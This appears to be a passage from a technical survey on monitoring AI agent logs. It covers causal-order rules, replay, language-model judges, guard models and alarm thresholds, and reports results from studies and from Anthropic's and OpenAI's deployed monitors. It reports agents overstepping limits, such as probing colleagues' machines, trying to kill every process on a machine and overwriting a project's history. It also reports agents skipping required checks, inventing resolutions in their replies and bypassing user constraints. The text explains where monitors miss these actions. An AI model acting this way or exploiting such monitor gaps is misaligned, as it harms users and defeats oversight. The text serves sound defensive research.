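A log that combines both agents' events in time order shows a failure at 10:05 and a merge at 10:06. When the committer decided to merge, the failure report was still on its way, and no agent had seen the events in this order. The combined log therefore makes it look as if the committer ignored the failure.

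Causal Past Logic is a temporal logic whose rules can refer only to events that happened before the decision in the sense of the happens-before relation. An event by another agent counts once a message, or a chain of messages, could have carried news of it to the agent that decides. The main part of the merge rule is

@Tester((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed).

The operator @Tester moves to the tester's latest event visible to the committer. S means "since", so the rule requires that the tests have passed and that no failure or new round of testing has followed. The rule also requires the result to be for the version the committer is about to merge. In the example, the rule permits the merge because the latest visible event is the pass.

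Each agent keeps a vector clock and attaches it to its messages, along with the values that the rules need. Bollig proved that the verdict computed from this information always agrees with the rule's definition, and checked the main definitions and the proof with the proof assistant Lean. For the full merge rule, which also involves a security agent, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test, the added data grew from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes as the number of agents rose from 2 to 32.

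The rule lets someone reviewing logs judge an agent's conduct separately from the safety of the whole system. The committer followed the rule, yet the system merged a change that had just failed a test. If the fault never affected a user, this was a near miss, and the fix is to make the committer request the latest status before merging.

The opposite error, a missed violation, is also possible. Suppose the tests passed at 10:05, the committer merged at 10:06, and the test report reached the committer at 10:07. An ordinary rule that requires a pass before every merge would raise no alarm, because the pass comes before the merge in the combined log. Under Causal Past Logic the merge violates the rule, because the committer could not yet see the pass. This is the multi-agent version of skipping a check and still getting a correct result.

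The method requires messages to carry the clocks, so it can't be applied to old logs that lack them unless the analyst can reconstruct who had received what. It would also underestimate an agent's knowledge if the agent learned of the failure from a shared file that the monitor doesn't cover. As with lookups, the fact that a report was visible to an agent doesn't prove that the agent took it into account.

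### Replaying a run with one event changed

When a reordering changes what an agent reads, an analyst can estimate how the agent would have reacted by sampling continuations, as described earlier for the booking run, but with the changed result in place of the logged one.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, describe a replay system called SymTrace. They built it to repair failed runs, but the same procedure could test a changed event. SymTrace records:

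- the task, the initial state and the configuration of the agents
- every request to a model, with its messages, settings and list of tools, and the response
- every tool call, with its arguments and result
- which events depended on which, and the order in which they occurred

A replay then has four steps:

1. Restart the agents from the recorded initial state.
2. Whenever they call a model or a tool, compare the request with the recorded one and return the recorded result. Stop if the requests differ.
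3. At the chosen point, make the change.
4. Let the models and tools run live from there.

In the second step, the tools don't execute again, so their effects on files and databases are missing. The operator has to restore those effects separately before the agents continue. Luan and colleagues guarantee a faithful replay only if the outside state has been reset, isolated or restored and the agents' software behaves deterministically when it receives the same results. SymTrace also leaves the scheduling of parallel work to the agents' own software. To test another order of parallel calls, an operator would have to delay some of them, as TSVD does.

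The researchers tested how well replay reproduces a known failure. They took 536 failed runs of web tasks on three multi-agent frameworks, replayed each one up to the step where it went wrong, and let it continue without any change. They made three attempts per run:

| Method | Same failure in a single attempt | Same failure in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting again from the beginning | 68.0% | 41.4% |
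| Replaying up to the faulty step | 80.8% | 52.4% |

Replay helped more when SymTrace restored more events. Its advantage in a single attempt was about 10 percentage points with two or three events restored and about 26 points with at least nine. In most runs, SymTrace restored only two or three events because the fault occurred early.

About a fifth of the replays didn't reproduce the failure, although the restored part was identical every time and the model's temperature (the setting for randomness) was zero. In one case, three replays from the same point led to three different answers without any tool call in between. In another, a website that had responded normally in the original run refused the request. A language model classified whether two failures were the same, sometimes wrongly, but an audit suggests that these errors explain only a small part of that fifth. A temperature of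 zero therefore doesn't guarantee the deterministic output that Khan assumes.

Because of this variation, the analyst needs a control group. In the folder example, the analyst could replay the run up to the listing, then generate 100 continuations in which the listing contains the report and 100 in which it is still empty. If the agent deletes the folder in 8 of the first 100, the estimated chance that it would delete a folder containing the report is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. The second 100 are the control, and they show how often the agent deletes the folder when nothing has changed. Without them, the analyst might attribute a random difference to the report.

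Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each from the beginning, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed to complete the task. These failures were not necessarily harmful, but they show that one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

### A proof of possibility and an estimate of behaviour

Reordering analysis and sampled replay answer different questions about the same log:

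| | Reordering analysis | Sampled replay |
|---|---|---|
| **What it establishes** | the harmful order was possible with the same calls | how often the agent reacts in a harmful way |
| **How far it reaches** | up to the first read whose value would differ | to the end of the run |
| **What it needs** | correct dependences between events | the same model, its configuration and a restored environment |
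| **Typical error** | a missing or spurious dependence | too few samples, or an environment that differs from the original |

A proof can identify an order so rare that no practical number of samples would include it, but it doesn't show how probable that order is, so a reviewer can't use it to rank near misses by likelihood. Sampling can estimate the probability, but only for a model and environment that the analyst can still run. If the provider has withdrawn the original model, a newer one used in its place may react differently.

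The proof and replay can be used together to cover different cases. In the folder example, the proof covers a report saved between the listing and the deletion, when the agent would have sent the same call. Replay covers a report saved before the listing, where the estimated chance of deletion is 8%. To calculate the probability of harm from either result, the operator also needs to know how often colleagues save files at those moments, which neither method measures. A Markov estimate of harm averages over many runs without separating these cases, so it can't establish that a particular order was possible in this run.

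### False alarms on real logs

No study appears to have measured how often reordering analysis raises false alarms on logs of real agents. The tests on Java programs don't establish this rate, because the threads in those programs didn't choose their next step with a language model.

Khan comes closest, with detectors that examine the logged order. Besides the editing task, where precision was 30%, Khan used a published collection of 1,242 traces from multi-agent systems and could convert 600 of them into the required format. The stale-generation detector raised no alarms on these 600, but this is weak evidence that it avoids false alarms, because few of the traces contained shared data that one agent read and another could change.

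Measuring the share of false alarms properly would require distinguishing alarms about impossible orders from alarms about possible orders that would have done no damage. An operator could use deliberate delays in a sandbox to try to force each predicted order, as with the backup, and then check the files and records. If forcing the order changed something the agent read, the operator would also need to continue the agent's run several times for each alarm. About 100 randomly chosen alarms would be enough to estimate the share of false ones to within roughly ten percentage points.

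## What does a language model add by reading the log?

A language model can interpret the text in the log, which the rules and Markov states described so far don't do. For example, an email that confirms a booking and one that discloses a customer's address to a stranger can leave the same sequence of tool calls and differ only in their text. When used as a judge, the model receives the task, the policy and all or part of the trace, and returns a verdict, the step the verdict is based on and usually a short reason. For the airline run, a correct answer would be "unsafe at call 3, because no earlier result contained the date of purchase".

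Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, sort the failures of agents that nobody has attacked by five questions a judge can ask about a step:

| Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Did the user authorise this action? | The user asks for a comparison of hotels, and the agent books one. |
| Can the system support it? | The agent tries to edit a document with an account that can only read. |
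| Does the evidence support the agent's claim? | A tool returns a price of 120 dollars, and the agent reports 90. |
| Did the agent follow the required process? | The agent transfers money without confirming the account and the amount. |
| Does the agent track the current state correctly? | An email fails to send, and the agent reports that it was sent. |

Guards and temporal rules can answer the fourth question and parts of the others. The first question is harder for them because it depends on what the user meant. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) describes an agent that is asked to reconcile an invoice but pays it instead. The vendor and the amount are right, so a rule about known payees would raise no alarm, but the user had authorised only a review.

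### Rules from the agent's own instructions

A judge needs to know what the agent was supposed to do. AgentPex, the Microsoft Research tool behind the figures from *Willful Disobedience*, takes the rules from the agent's own instructions:

1. A language model lists the explicit rules in the instructions and tool descriptions. They cover messages to the user, the order of steps, forbidden sequences and the arguments of calls.
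2. From the user's task, a model predicts a plan and, where the starting data is available, the correct final state.
3. Separate judges compare the trace with each list and give a score from 0 to 100.
4. A formula combines the scores: final score = min(lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores).

The minimum in the last step prevents good scores on minor matters from hiding a serious failure.

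In one airline run, a customer with seven reservations asked the agent to cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two, and the benchmark gave it full marks. AgentPex gave it 85, partly because the agent never reopened the reservations to confirm the cancellations. A cancellation can fail without an error message, so the omission could matter. However, the requirement to check came from a plan the model had predicted, and comparing a run with only one plan may raise false alarms when the agent follows a different but sound plan.

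The study covered 424 τ²-bench runs by three models. Besides the trivial violations above, AgentPex found seven cases where o4-mini changed an account without verifying the customer's identity. The other two models never did this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet skipped a verification 30 times. These counts include runs that failed.

The evidence on accuracy is limited. People checked 13 violations that AgentPex had reported in the telephone support runs and found no false alarms, which puts precision at 75% or higher with 95% confidence. They saw AgentPex's verdict and score while checking, which may have influenced them. They examined only two evaluations without a violation, too few to estimate the detection rate.

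Evaluating one run took about nine model calls, 139 seconds and 1.9 US cents. At that price, evaluating 10,000 runs would cost 190 dollars, far less than paying people to read them.

### Skipped checks with a correct refund

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested whether a judge can find a skipped check when the result was right. A script handled refund requests at a simulated support desk without mistakes. A program then changed one step and replayed the run, so each faulty run had a clean original for comparison. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, and 175 of the faulty runs still ended with the right refund or referral.

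| Monitor | Faulty runs with the right outcome flagged | Faulty runs with a wrong outcome flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules | 42.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Model that reads only the request and the final reply | 45.1% | 84.0% | 33% |
| Model that checks each step | 76.6% | 98.4% | 0% |
| Majority of three verdicts by that model | 76.0% | 96.0% | 1% |
| Smaller model that checks each step | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |

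The smaller model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) has the highest detection rate because it flagged almost everything. Mohammadi therefore also calculates

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged.

Δ was about −0.01 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one (Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters) when it checked each step. When the larger model read only the request and the reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on the type. It flagged the clean originals just as often, so Δ was zero and its flags did not distinguish the faults from the clean originals.

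As in the airline example, the agent in 25 runs skipped the eligibility check but still refunded the right amount. The step-checking model flagged all 25, so its detection rate for such runs is at least 86% with 95% confidence. It also flagged all 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the policy, which the fixed rules missed. A stricter rule that prescribed the whole sequence caught those 50, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the eight rules had passed. The step-checking model flagged only 4 of the 47.

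These were easy conditions, with a short written procedure and about six steps per run. The judge did much worse when the agent followed the procedure and then made something up in its reply. One invented sentence offered a voucher, and the judge caught it every time. It caught the other three sentences once in 42 runs. In one of the misses, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the log, but the judge reported a clean run with 92% confidence.

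The real agent's mistakes were also harder to find than the inserted ones. The judge flagged 6 of the 13 runs that the rules or the outcome showed to be faulty. In the other 7, the agent had stopped after looking up the order and written a reply that sounded like a resolution.

### Long runs without an attacker

HINTBench tests judges on longer runs, which average 24 steps. Wang, Hou and colleagues built most of it by generating safe runs and inserting one to three failures into some of them. Three annotators reviewed 1,147 candidates, and only runs that all three accepted could enter the dataset. Any two annotators agreed on about 81% of the candidates, so real logs probably contain many borderline runs of the kind this test leaves out.

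The rates below, for the 400 risky and 136 safe synthetic runs, are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number.

| Reader | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people (average of three) | about 94% | about 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.5% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.5% | 40.4% |
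| Kimi K2.5 | 83.0% | 15.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.8% | 11.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 raised about as many false alarms as the trained people but missed four times as many risky runs. The models with higher detection rates also raised more false alarms. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6's mean F1 fell from 79 to 75 when its thinking budget was raised from zero to 32,000 tokens.

Judges often name the wrong step even when their verdict on the run is right. A step counted as correct if it was within three steps of the labelled one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an F1 of 59, and the trained people reached 90. When they also had to identify which of the five kinds of failure had occurred, the scores fell to 46 and 82. Someone who follows up an alarm should therefore read more of the run than the step the judge names.

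The benchmark selects failures with serious consequences, such as a wrong payment or an unauthorised disclosure. Many of its runs may show the damage in the log, which would make them easier to detect than near misses.

### Judging one call at a time

A judge can also assess each call from the request and the earlier steps alone. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, built a test set of 7,188 such steps, labelled safe, controversial or unsafe. They also trained a guard model, TS-Guard, by reinforcement learning to answer three questions:

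- Is the user's request harmful?
- Does the call follow an instruction that an attacker planted?
- Is the call itself safe?

Each wrong answer reduced the reward by a third. The following rates are for 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, which was not in the training data. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates.

| Model | Unsafe steps flagged | Safe steps flagged |
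|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 62.2% |
| ShieldAgent | 97.2% | 53.8% |
| TS-Guard | 89.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.9% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.7% | 1.5% |

These rates are per step. If errors were independent, a 7.4% false-alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm in more than half of sound ten-call runs. The unsafe steps again come from attacks rather than honest mistakes.

### Guard models trained on unsafe text

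Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are content-moderation models that classify messages as safe or unsafe. They work when the wording reveals the danger. On steps from AgentHarm, a collection in which users openly ask for harmful things, they flagged 81% and 85% of the unsafe steps, respectively. The unsafe steps from AgentDojo look like ordinary calls, such as a payment to the wrong account, and the models missed most of them.

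The results on HINTBench are similar. Qwen3Guard flagged 5 of the 400 risky runs. AgentDoG-Qwen-7B, a guard trained on agent runs, flagged 383 of the risky runs but also 126 of the 136 safe ones. Wang, Hou and colleagues used each guard with its original instructions, and adapting the guards to the task might have improved the results.

### Reading a model's internal states

Jiao and Anderson investigated whether guard models fail to detect unsafe tool use or detect it without reflecting it in their verdicts. They compared pairs of runs with identical messages and an identical final call, but in the unsafe run of each pair, the called tool's description lacked some information. Three guard models gave the unsafe run the higher risk score no more often than chance.

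The researchers then examined the activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes while reading. For each layer, they took the average difference between unsafe and safe runs, then scored the runs in new pairs by how far their activations lay in that direction. In the best layers, the unsafe run scored higher in up to 94% of pairs for the guards and up to 98% for general-purpose models. Accuracy fell to near chance when they changed the description of a tool that the agent never called. The direction for harmful text was almost unrelated to the one for unsafe tool use, which helps explain why training on harmful text does little to improve detection of unsafe tool use.

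Their own detector, TACIT, applies a linear probe to a model's activations:

P(unsafe) = σ(**u** · **x** + c).

Here **x** is the list of activations from one layer, **u** and c are learned from labelled runs, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The model stays unchanged, and the result comes quickly because the model generates no text.

On six benchmarks, the best existing guard had a mean F1 of 62.3, the probe 80.7 and a version that combines several layers 86.2. But the probe had trained on other runs from the same benchmarks. When the researchers left each test benchmark out of training, the guard scored 61.1, the probe 62.6 and the combined version 65.7. The activations contain the information, but a probe trained on one set of hazards finds few of another kind. An operator also needs a model with accessible activations, and the probe gives only a probability, without a step or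 a reason for a reviewer to check.

### Compressing long traces

In a long trace, a few important lines can be separated by hundreds of harmless ones. The monitor MAGE addresses this by keeping running notes, but it has to choose what to record without seeing the later steps that determine what matters. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compresses the trace after the run is complete. One model is trained to read the whole trace and produce 16 vectors that carry evidence of risk. A second model reads the original trace together with these vectors and gives the verdict.

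On ASSEBench, a collection of labelled agent runs, the results with Qwen3-8B as the underlying model were:

| Method | Accuracy | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.2% | 64.5% |
| MAGE | 83.1% | 80.9% |
| TRACE | 91.6% | 87.2% |

Hong and colleagues tested the effect of length using texts from LongSafety, a benchmark on safety in long contexts. As the context grew from nothing to more than 8,000 words, TRACE's score fell from about 79% to 76%, MAGE's from 78% to 55%, and the fine-tuned model's to below 50%. This is good evidence that longer contexts make some judges perform worse, but weaker evidence about real logs, because the researchers ordered the paragraphs from most to least relevant.

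Removing the 16 vectors reduced TRACE's accuracy on R-Judge from 93.4% to 47.9%. That doesn't prove that compression accounts for the difference, because most of the training takes place in the compressor and the second model is frozen apart from its final layer. People also can't read the vectors, so a reviewer can't see which evidence led to an alarm.

### Repeated verdicts

The same judge can give different verdicts on the same run. Mohammadi repeated the test two months later with the same model and instructions but a newer version of the software that runs the model. The step-checking judge gave the same verdict as before on 392 of the 400 runs, while the judge that read only the reply did so on 289. Small technical changes seem more likely to alter a judge's verdict when it has too little evidence.

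Taking a majority of three verdicts tripled the cost without a measurable gain. All three verdicts missed 32 of the 42 invented promises that the majority missed. Repeating the judgment can average out random errors, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. *Willful Disobedience* reports only one round of judging, so its scores don't show how much a second round would differ.

### Knowing how the run ended

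A language model that judges a run from the whole log also sees the outcome. It might be too lenient about a skipped check if the customer ended up satisfied, or too harsh on a step that was reasonable at the time if the log shows damage. People make this error when they judge decisions in hindsight, but no published study seems to have tested directly whether models make it when they judge agent runs.

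Related evidence indicates that judges are suggestible. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that could run code and inspect the agent's workspace. The test added a remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the run and thought the agent might not have finished. About one in ten correct verdicts changed, although the remark contained no evidence. The more often a judge investigated, the more its verdicts changed. The verdicts concerned task success, so the effect may be larger or smaller for safety verdicts.

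Hiding the ending also removes information. Wang, Hou and colleagues cut each risky run after its first risky action and compared these with 400 partial runs with no risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 40% of the risky runs, down from 87.5% for complete runs, and its false alarm rate fell from 24% to 6.5%. Some of the difference may be because the model no longer saw the consequences. But the complete runs could also contain two further failures, and the two sets of safe runs differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ending.

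In Mohammadi's test, the step-checking judge flagged every skipped eligibility check, whether the refund was right or wrong. The judge showed no sign of being more lenient when the refund was right, but because it caught every skipped check, the test could not show whether the outcome would affect its judgment in harder cases.

A cleaner experiment would give a judge the airline run twice, once with a later entry saying the refund was owed and once with an entry saying it wasn't. Any difference in the verdicts on call 3 would be due to the ending. Until someone runs that experiment, an operator can hide the ending from the judge. Mou and colleagues do so, and *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges, gives the judge only what the agent had available at the step being judged and what it then did. A second judge could read the complete trace for errors that appear only later, such as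 a false report of success.

### Combining rules and judges

*Willful Disobedience* recommends leaving exact checks to programs and using a model only where a rule needs interpretation. Different ways of combining programs and models produce different errors.

If rules select the runs that a judge reads, the judge can remove false alarms but can't recover a run that the rules passed. The rates multiply:

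detection rate = rules' rate × judge's rate on the hazardous runs they flag.

The same calculation on the sound runs gives the false alarm rate. The general approval rules described earlier flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of benign runs. If a judge with Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection and false alarm rates on HINTBench read the flagged runs, and its errors were independent of the rules' errors, the combination would detect 61% of successful attacks and raise false alarms on 7% of benign runs. The figures come from different benchmarks, so this estimate only illustrates the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

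In Mohammadi's counts, the step-checking judge alone found 257 of the 300 faults. On the same set of runs, it would have found 198 if it had read only those that the rules flagged. Counting an alarm from either the rules or the judge would have found 259. Since a judge costs about two cents per run, many operators could have it read every run and use the rules as an additional check.

A judge can also answer a single question that a rule leaves open. In roughly 700 of the τ-bench runs described earlier, a text search found no permission before the change. A model could read those conversations and decide whether the customer had agreed in other words. The temporal rule would then use that answer to classify the run, and a reviewer could check the answer against one or two messages.

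### How developers review their own agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that works alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access. The new monitor reads the whole trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

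To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but the company published neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. It notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same action in a replay. It also says the first version was deliberately conservative and that the company has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

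Several of the HINTBench researchers work at Baidu, which audits its office agents internally. The benchmark includes 30 risky and 30 safe runs reconstructed from patterns in those audits, without the original logs. The best judges reached a mean F1 of about 78 on these runs, but 60 runs are too few to rank the judges reliably.

OpenAI rated all the actions that its monitor missed as low severity. In one, without a good reason, the agent connected to other machines and tried to connect to some that belonged to other employees. In another, after its commands had stopped responding, the agent tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine, but the command timed out and never ran. OpenAI doesn't explain the rating, which is reasonable if nothing important was running there. But if the rating depends on the time-out, it reflects luck, and a reviewer looking for near misses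 would have to rate the command by what it could have stopped.

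## How should false alarms be weighed against missed hazards?

Suppose an airline's agents complete 10,000 runs in a month, and 100 of them (1%) are hazardous. The table applies the error rates of two monitors described earlier to these runs: the general approval rules that Kekatos and colleagues replayed on logs, and the Markov chain of Dhodapkar and Pishori. The rates come from other test sets, one with planted attacks and one with simulated data leaks, so the table only illustrates the arithmetic.

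| | Approval rules | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| False alarm rate | 29.3% | 11.8% |
| Hazardous runs flagged (of 100) | 70 | 95 |
| Sound runs flagged (of 9,900) | 2,901 | 1,168 |
| Precision | 2.4% | 7.5% |

Almost all the alarms are false, because there are 99 sound runs for every hazardous one. But they still save work, because a reviewer would have to read about 100 randomly chosen runs to find a hazardous one, compared with 42 alarms from the rules or 13 from the chain.

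### How good a monitor has to be

Let π be the prevalence, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The odds that an alarm is right are then

π/(1 − π) × *d*/*f*.

The second factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more often the monitor flags a hazardous run than a sound one. At a prevalence of 1%, the first factor is 1/99. For half the alarms to be right, the odds must be 1, so the likelihood ratio must be 99. The approval rules have a ratio of 2.4, and the Markov chain has a ratio of 8.0.

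Catching more hazardous runs can't close this gap. If the chain caught every one, its precision would rise only from 7.5% to 7.9%, whereas halving its false alarm rate would raise precision to 14%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate also limits the performance of programs that look for break-ins on computer networks.

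A monitor with fixed error rates has higher precision when the hazard is more common. In the IBM study, about 7% of the annotated airline runs were near misses. At that prevalence, a likelihood ratio of 13 is enough for half the alarms to be right, and a monitor with the chain's error rates would have a precision of 38%. An operator should therefore calculate precision separately for each kind of hazard.

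Published evaluations can hide the problem because their test sets contain so many bad runs. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and that none of the evaluations varied this share. In the paper's own tests, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of the runs were attacks, or about 12 false alarms for every correct alarm. Changing only the share of benign runs that were hard to tell from attacks moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

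In a similar example, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 97% to 99% on a test set in which 87% of the runs had failed. With a detection rate of 63.2% and a false alarm rate of 10%, precision would be 25% if one run in twenty failed and 6% if one in a hundred did.

### Small test sets and unfamiliar logs

The Markov chain was tested on only 34 safe runs and raised 4 false alarms, so its true false alarm rate could be between 5% and 27%. At those rates, it would raise about 500 to 2,700 false alarms on the airline's 9,900 safe runs, and its precision would be between 3% and 16%. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false alarm rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 safe runs with no false alarms.

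A larger test set doesn't help if the operator's logs differ from it. The calculation assumes that the monitor flags the same share of sound runs and the same share of hazardous runs in the logs as in the test set. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on AgentDojo, where none ranked the runs better than chance. One of these designs had reached an AUROC of 0.996 when they both trained and tested it on AgentDojo.

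A language-model monitor not trained on either benchmark did much better on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.930. Its precision would still be only 9.6% if 2% of runs were attacks. An operator therefore has to measure the error rates on a sample of its own logs.

### A threshold from the two costs

Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. If the score is a probability, the best threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that a call is hazardous, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed hazard, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. An alarm then costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and silence costs *pM*. The alarm is cheaper when

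*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed hazard is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a sequence is a 50% probability that it is hazardous. If a missed hazard is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9.1%.

In an invented example, a guard can hold an agent's call until an employee has looked at it, and each needless hold costs 5 euros in delay and staff time:

| Action | Cost of a missed hazard | Threshold |
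|---|---|---|
| Changing a passenger's seat, which staff can change back | 5 euros | 5 ÷ (5 + 5) = 50% |
| Deleting a folder that may have no backup | 2,000 euros | 5 ÷ (5 + 2,000) = 0.25% |

The guard should hold the deletion even if it is almost certainly safe, and let the seat change through unless it is more likely wrong than right. A single threshold for all calls would be far too strict for the seat change or far too lax for the deletion.

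When a language model supplies the probability, the operator should apply the weights for false alarms and missed hazards in code and keep them out of the prompt. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, asked four model-based code reviewers how likely each of 720 patches was to fail its tests. Half of the patches failed. Some prompts described the two possible errors as equally serious, and others described accepting a bad patch as ten times as serious as rejecting a good one and gave the matching threshold. These weights don't affect whether a patch works, but the reported probabilities changed by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. For three of the four reviewers, this was clearly more than the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt.

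The changed probabilities led to bad decisions. With a penalty of 1 for rejecting a good patch, rejecting everything would have averaged 1 per pair of patches. The reviewers' own decisions under the unequal penalties averaged between 1.4 and 3.7 per pair. When code applied the same threshold to the probabilities from the equal-penalty prompt, the average fell to between 1.0 and 1.1. That is still no better than rejecting everything, so a correct threshold can't make up for probabilities that barely separate good patches from bad ones.

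### Reading a log and blocking a call

In log review, every alarm takes a reader's time, whether it is right or wrong. Because the logged run did no harm, overlooking a near miss matters only for the later damage that the operator could have prevented by fixing the fault.

The earlier example put the probability of a lasting loss from the skipped booking check at 2%. With a refund of 312 euros, the expected loss is about 6 euros per run. If the agent would otherwise skip the check in 100 more runs before anyone noticed, finding the fault now would save about 620 euros. Suppose reading a trace takes ten minutes and costs 5 euros. An alarm is worth reading if *p* × 620 is more than 5, so the threshold for *p* is about 0.8%. On these assumptions, the approval rules' alarms would be worth reading even though their precision is only 2.4%.

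Once engineers have fixed a fault, such as a skipped check, further reports of it add little. A reviewer should therefore group alarms by likely cause and read a few from each group before reading any group in full.

Blocking a live call interferes with someone's work, and how much depends on what happens next. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or refuses the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. After a refusal, the agent usually finds another way, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If each false alarm ended the session instead, the threshold for blocking would have to be much higher.

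The reader's time and the damage done by a false alarm can also enter the calculation separately. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI's automated code reviewer weighs them. Let *S* be what a correct comment saves, *V* the cost of checking it, and *F* the further cost if it is wrong. A comment is worth making when *pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* is positive, which rearranges to

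*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

If a correct comment saves 100 euros, checking any comment costs 5 and a wrong one costs another 10, a comment is worth posting when its probability of being correct is above 15/110, or about 14%. OpenAI chose to accept a somewhat lower detection rate in exchange for higher precision, reasoning that developers bypass tools that raise too many false alarms.

### Requiring one monitor or both

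An operator with two monitors can raise an alarm when either one flags a run, or only when both do. If their errors are independent, requiring both multiplies their rates, as when a judge reads only the runs that rules have flagged. If either is enough, the detection rate is

1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂),

and the same formula with *f*₁ and *f*₂ gives the false alarm rate.

For the approval rules and the Markov chain at a prevalence of 1%, this gives:

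| Alarm when | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Alarms in 10,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either flags the run | 98.4% | 37.6% | 3,825 | 2.6% |
| Both flag the run | 66.4% | 3.5% | 409 | 16.2% |

It makes sense to accept an alarm from either monitor when missed hazards are a very serious problem, and to require alarms from both when false alarms are. An operator reviewing logs can combine the two approaches by first reading the runs that both monitors flagged, then those that only one flagged.

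Different monitors' errors are seldom independent. Both of these monitors react to emails sent outside the organisation, for example, so they would probably raise many of the same false alarms. Requiring both to flag a sequence would remove fewer false alarms than the table suggests, and accepting a flag from either would catch fewer additional hazards.

Claude Code's deployed classifier refuses an action only if two stages both flag it. In the first stage, a model outputs yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. The second stage runs only on actions the first one flags, and examines the same input with written reasoning. The first stage alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5% and missed 6.6% of dangerous actions. Adding the second stage cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. The likelihood ratio rose from 11 to about 200.

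### Error rates of deployed monitors

A detection rate 200 times the false-alarm rate is above the ratio of 99 needed for half the alarms to be right at a prevalence of 1%. But Anthropic measured this ratio per action, and dangerous actions are probably a much smaller share of actions than hazardous runs are of runs. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, about 17% of the refusals would be right. If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action also gives a 33% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 actions.

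Anthropic measured the false-alarm rate on 10,000 actual tool calls by its employees, and the miss rate on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few actions, the 95% interval for the 17% miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

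Results on other test sets differ widely. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable monitor for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The monitor reviews only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox.

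| Monitor | Test set | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Actions and calls from real sessions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code | Synthetic data theft | 5.7% of 1,000 | – |
| Claude Code | Ambiguous tasks | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| Codex | Synthetic actions beyond the user's intention | 9.7% | – |
| Codex | Real actions that users had approved | – | 0.9% |

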